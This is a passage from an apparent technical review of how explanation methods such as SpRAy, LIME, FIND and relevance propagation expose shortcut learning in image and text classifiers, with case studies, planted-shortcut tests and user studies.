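Inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), makes a heatmap for every picture of a class, brings the heatmaps to the same size and connects each one to those most similar to it. In a matrix $W$, the entry $w_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are connected and 0 otherwise. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of connections, the program computes the eigenvalues of

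$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no connections between them. For example, four heatmaps that form two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. Groups in real data usually have a few connections between them, so they show up as several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses: horses with riders, hurdles and other surroundings of the sport, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide ones. It also exposed a shortcut in the deep network, which recognised some aeroplanes by the edges of the image. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this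 shortcut when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

### Newsgroup headers and names

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, another older kind of classifier, to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on new posts from the same collection, but like the linear newsgroup classifier that used "henry" as evidence for space, it relied on words unrelated to the topic. LIME's explanations highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the post headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters.

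To measure the harm, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each topic. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the words that would not be useful elsewhere:

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would pick the worse classifier. In each version of the experiment, 100 crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw explanations of both classifiers side by side, with at most six words for each of six posts. They were good at picking the better classifier with every explanation method, and best with LIME on posts that a program had selected.

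The program was designed to show the workers as many important words as possible in few posts. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of post $i$, the word's overall importance is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$. The value of a set of posts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations, so a second post with the same words adds nothing. Adding the post that increases this value most at each step always reaches at least 63% of the highest possible value.

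Other workers repaired the original classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten workers each produced a new classifier, and five more workers then improved each of those. After a third round there were 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know these pages existed. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier and removed about 200 words.

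### Marks outside the lungs

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined deep networks of the kind that other researchers had reported as accurate detectors of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. As was usual for such networks, the positive and negative training images came from different sources, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the label. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

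To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many reference images, in this case X-rays without COVID-19. The heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the letters that label the sides of the body, arrows drawn on the images, the image edges and the diaphragm. As a second check, the researchers trained a pair of networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs, but often also the letters and the image borders.

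The researchers then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, a roughly millionfold increase in the odds. They also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps had as large an effect on the positive image, and only about four did on the negative one. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

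Each of these effects comes from a single image, so the edits show that the shortcuts exist but not how often they determine a diagnosis. The drop in performance at other hospitals suggests that they often do. This drop may understate the problem, because DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also work on data from elsewhere. Good performance at a new hospital therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned to recognise the disease.

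They propose better data as the remedy, and later work has looked for shortcuts in the datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each search for one kind of shortcut. These classifiers detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a dataset from computer scientists, but no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason few models were fit for clinical use a year into the pandemic, and offers free tools for checking X-ray collections before training.

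### Switching off filters

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people correct a text classifier directly. The networks followed Kim's design, with 30 filters covering two, three or four words. For each filter, people saw a word cloud of the n-grams that max pooling had selected from the training texts, with larger type for higher values. The paper presents this as a use of LRP, but for such a simple network it amounts to looking up the selected n-grams.

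Ten crowd workers judged which class each cloud belonged to. If the majority disagreed with the filter's output weights, the researchers switched the filter off. With the pooled numbers in a list $p$ and the output weights in a matrix $W$, the class probabilities become

$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl((W \odot Q)\,p + b\bigr)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $Q$ has zeros in the columns of the disabled filters and ones elsewhere. They then retrained the output layer and left the filters unchanged.

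A preliminary experiment on Yelp reviews showed that the workers' judgements were informative. Switching off the ten best-rated filters hurt the classifier more than switching off the middle ten, and switching off the ten worst-rated ones slightly improved it.

The main test used the same two topics and web pages as Ribeiro and colleagues. Many of the filters for atheism responded to names such as "Keith" and "Schneider". Workers' answers led to the removal of about 14 of the 30 filters. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. The gain was smaller for a sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews, which had no such obvious shortcuts. One of its removed filters responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often occur in favourable reviews.

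Gender bias was harder to remove. In a classifier that sorts biographies into surgeons and nurses, disabling about 11 filters reduced the gap between the genders in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163, and the gap in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. In a classifier for abusive language, the same procedure increased the bias. Many of its filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers had kept these filters because they suited the class. When one annotator disabled every filter involving gender, 18 on average, most bias measures improved, but the F1 score fell by about 4%.

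This happens because one filter can respond to several things, as Jacovi and colleagues had observed. The filter must be kept or removed as a whole, even if only some of the phrases it responds to are harmful. The approach also takes more work on larger models. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that BERT has 768 features before its output layer. Their results for LSTMs were less promising, possibly because the word clouds did not describe the LSTMs' features accurately.

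### Relevance as a correction signal

Relevance can also guide corrections without a person's involvement. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) used AttnLRP to study language models that take pictures or sound along with text and sometimes hallucinate, for example by describing an object that is not in the picture. They found that the text received most of the relevance, and that this imbalance tended to be greatest when the model was wrong.

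Their method is also called LIME, but it has nothing to do with the older LIME. Before the model produces each token, the method slightly changes the keys and values in the attention layers to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i \in P} \log \frac{\exp(\Phi_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\Phi_k/\tau)} \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $P$ is the set of tokens from the picture or sound, $\Phi_i$ is the relevance of token $i$, and $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The first term falls as these tokens gain relevance. The second keeps the next-token probabilities close to the original ones. The method discards the changes after each token and never alters the model's weights.

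| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on whether an object is in a picture | 79.83% | 87.89% |
| LLaVA-1.5, captions with an invented object | 52% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, captions with an invented object | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio, accuracy on whether a sound is in a recording | 56.19% | 63.36% |

LLaVA's captions also mentioned fewer of the objects actually in the pictures (72%, down from 75.2%), so part of that improvement may come from less detailed captions. Qwen2.5-VL had no such drop.

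The method clearly reduces hallucinations, but this is only modest evidence that the relevance scores are faithful. Another method, which changes the model's internal vectors without using LRP, reached 87.00% on the first test. The share of relevance that LLaVA assigned to the picture rose from 0.10 to 0.17, but the method optimises this share, so the rise is not independent evidence. The method also runs several rounds of optimisation for each token, which slows the model.

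Allouche and Keshet mention another 2026 method, concept-guided fine-tuning, which retrains a model so that its relevance maps match meaningful concepts. The retrained model would still need testing on images without the shortcut, because retraining might improve its relevance maps more than its behaviour.

### Brain signals and DNA

The same methods work on inputs other than text and images, once someone has decided what counts as a feature. In an EEG recording, for example, a feature is the voltage at one scalp electrode at one moment. Adding up each electrode's scores over time gives a map of the head, which a neuroscientist can compare with the brain areas expected to be active in the task.

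In DNA, a feature is the base at one position in the sequence. A network usually receives four numbers per position, a 1 for the base that is present and a 0 for each of the other three. A reference of four zeros would represent a position without a base, which does not occur in real DNA. When Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on DNA, they instead used the typical frequencies of the four bases as the reference.

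### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

Success stories do not reveal how often explanations miss a fault, because nobody reports a shortcut that nobody found. Planting the fault solves this problem. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added made-up tokens to film reviews and Wikipedia comments and set the labels to match. They used three kinds of shortcut:

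- Single token: one token means class 0, and another means class 1.
- Token in context: these tokens determine the class only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the class.

Real classifiers learn similar rules. For example, BERT models trained on long film reviews can largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10".

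The altered examples made each dataset 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues then trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM on the enlarged datasets. These models were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts whose labels depended only on the shortcut, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. This confirms that the new models had learned from the altered examples to rely on the planted tokens.

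Precision is the share of an explanation's top $k$ words that are planted tokens, where $k$ is the number of planted tokens. Rank is the position of the last planted token in the list. If the two planted tokens come first and fourth, the precision is 0.5 and the rank is 4.

Bastings and colleagues compared many versions of gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME. Some of the most popular versions did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well on BERT. Details such as the reference input, or whether the explanation starts from the score or the probability, could change the result a lot. In one film review, the word "eastwood" got the highest score from the gradient norm and the lowest from both LIME and gradient times input. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*,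 Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) summarise the findings as showing that the best method depends on the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

A developer can use this protocol to choose a method for a particular classifier and a suspected kind of shortcut. But if the shortcut is a pair of tokens in a certain order, even a perfect heatmap would highlight both tokens without showing that their order matters.

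### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the user does not know what to look for. They worked with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. To one class of training images they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They measured a model's dependence on the added signal as

$$P\bigl(\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the signal} \;\big|\; \text{prediction is not } j \text{ without it}\bigr)$$

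where $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. Models above 0.85 counted as faulty, and models below 0.1 for every signal as normal.

When the researchers knew the signal and tested images containing it, gradients and related methods detected the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. The methods also marked the signal for normal models that did not depend on it. On images without the signal, the explanations of faulty and normal models were too similar to show conclusively which model was faulty.

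The explanations in this last failure may still have been faithful, because a heatmap cannot show a tag that isn't in the image. In the successful cases, the inputs all contained the shortcut. The tag was in a fifth of the horse pictures, and "Posting" was in more than a fifth of the newsgroup posts, so a modest sample of explanations was enough to reveal both.

The shortcuts were also in specific parts of the input, and people could see at once that they were irrelevant. Blur, by contrast, affects a whole region and has no outline to highlight. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly note that no selection of image patches can explain a classifier that labels every sepia photograph "retro". The equivalent for text might be a classifier that relies on a review's length or punctuation style.

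Finally, in the successful cases someone followed up the heatmap by editing the input or testing the model on new data. This requires a suspicion to test, but the suspicion can come from the heatmaps themselves. SpRAy found the padding shortcut by comparing heatmaps across a whole class, although it still needed images that contained the padding.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It evaluates methods by comparing their explanations of models with and without a shortcut. If the explanations differ, they contain useful information, but an auditor usually has no copy of the model without the shortcut for comparison.

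### What people learn from explanations

Whether people notice a fault is a separate question from whether the explanation contains it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them:

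| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The effect is large, but the same students answered questions about the same pictures twice. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, and a control group would have shown how many.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with such a control. Their 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They were randomly assigned to two groups, only one of which was warned about possible shortcuts. Participants saw either SmoothGrad heatmaps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. Without the warning, no explanation helped them detect the faulty models. With the warning, the only method that helped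 was one that measures how much a model depends on a concept chosen by the user, and it worked only for visible shortcuts.

The results probably differ from those of the wolf study because snow filled the background of the wolf pictures, the students had seen the classifier make mistakes that fitted the snow explanation, and LIME shows a few solid patches instead of scattered pixels. A task where the fault is easy to see may therefore make heatmaps seem more helpful than they are in practice.

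*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) tested nine methods on a convolutional classifier, four that selected single words and five that selected n-grams. People used the explanations to learn how the model behaves, to see why it made a prediction, and to investigate predictions it was uncertain about. The methods differed in how well they served each purpose, so a method that does well on one task may not do well on another.

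In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output on new inputs, an ability they call simulatability. This is a stricter test than asking people to guess a prediction from its own heatmap, where a highlighted word such as "dull" may reveal the answer. They tested five methods on text and tabular data, and LIME clearly helped only with tabular data. A method that compares an input with typical examples helped people predict how the model would respond to a changed input. They found no clear evidence of a benefit in most other cases.

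The participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones had helped. Developers who want to know whether a heatmap is useful therefore have to compare how well users predict the classifier's output, or catch its errors, with and without it, rather than ask users whether they like it.
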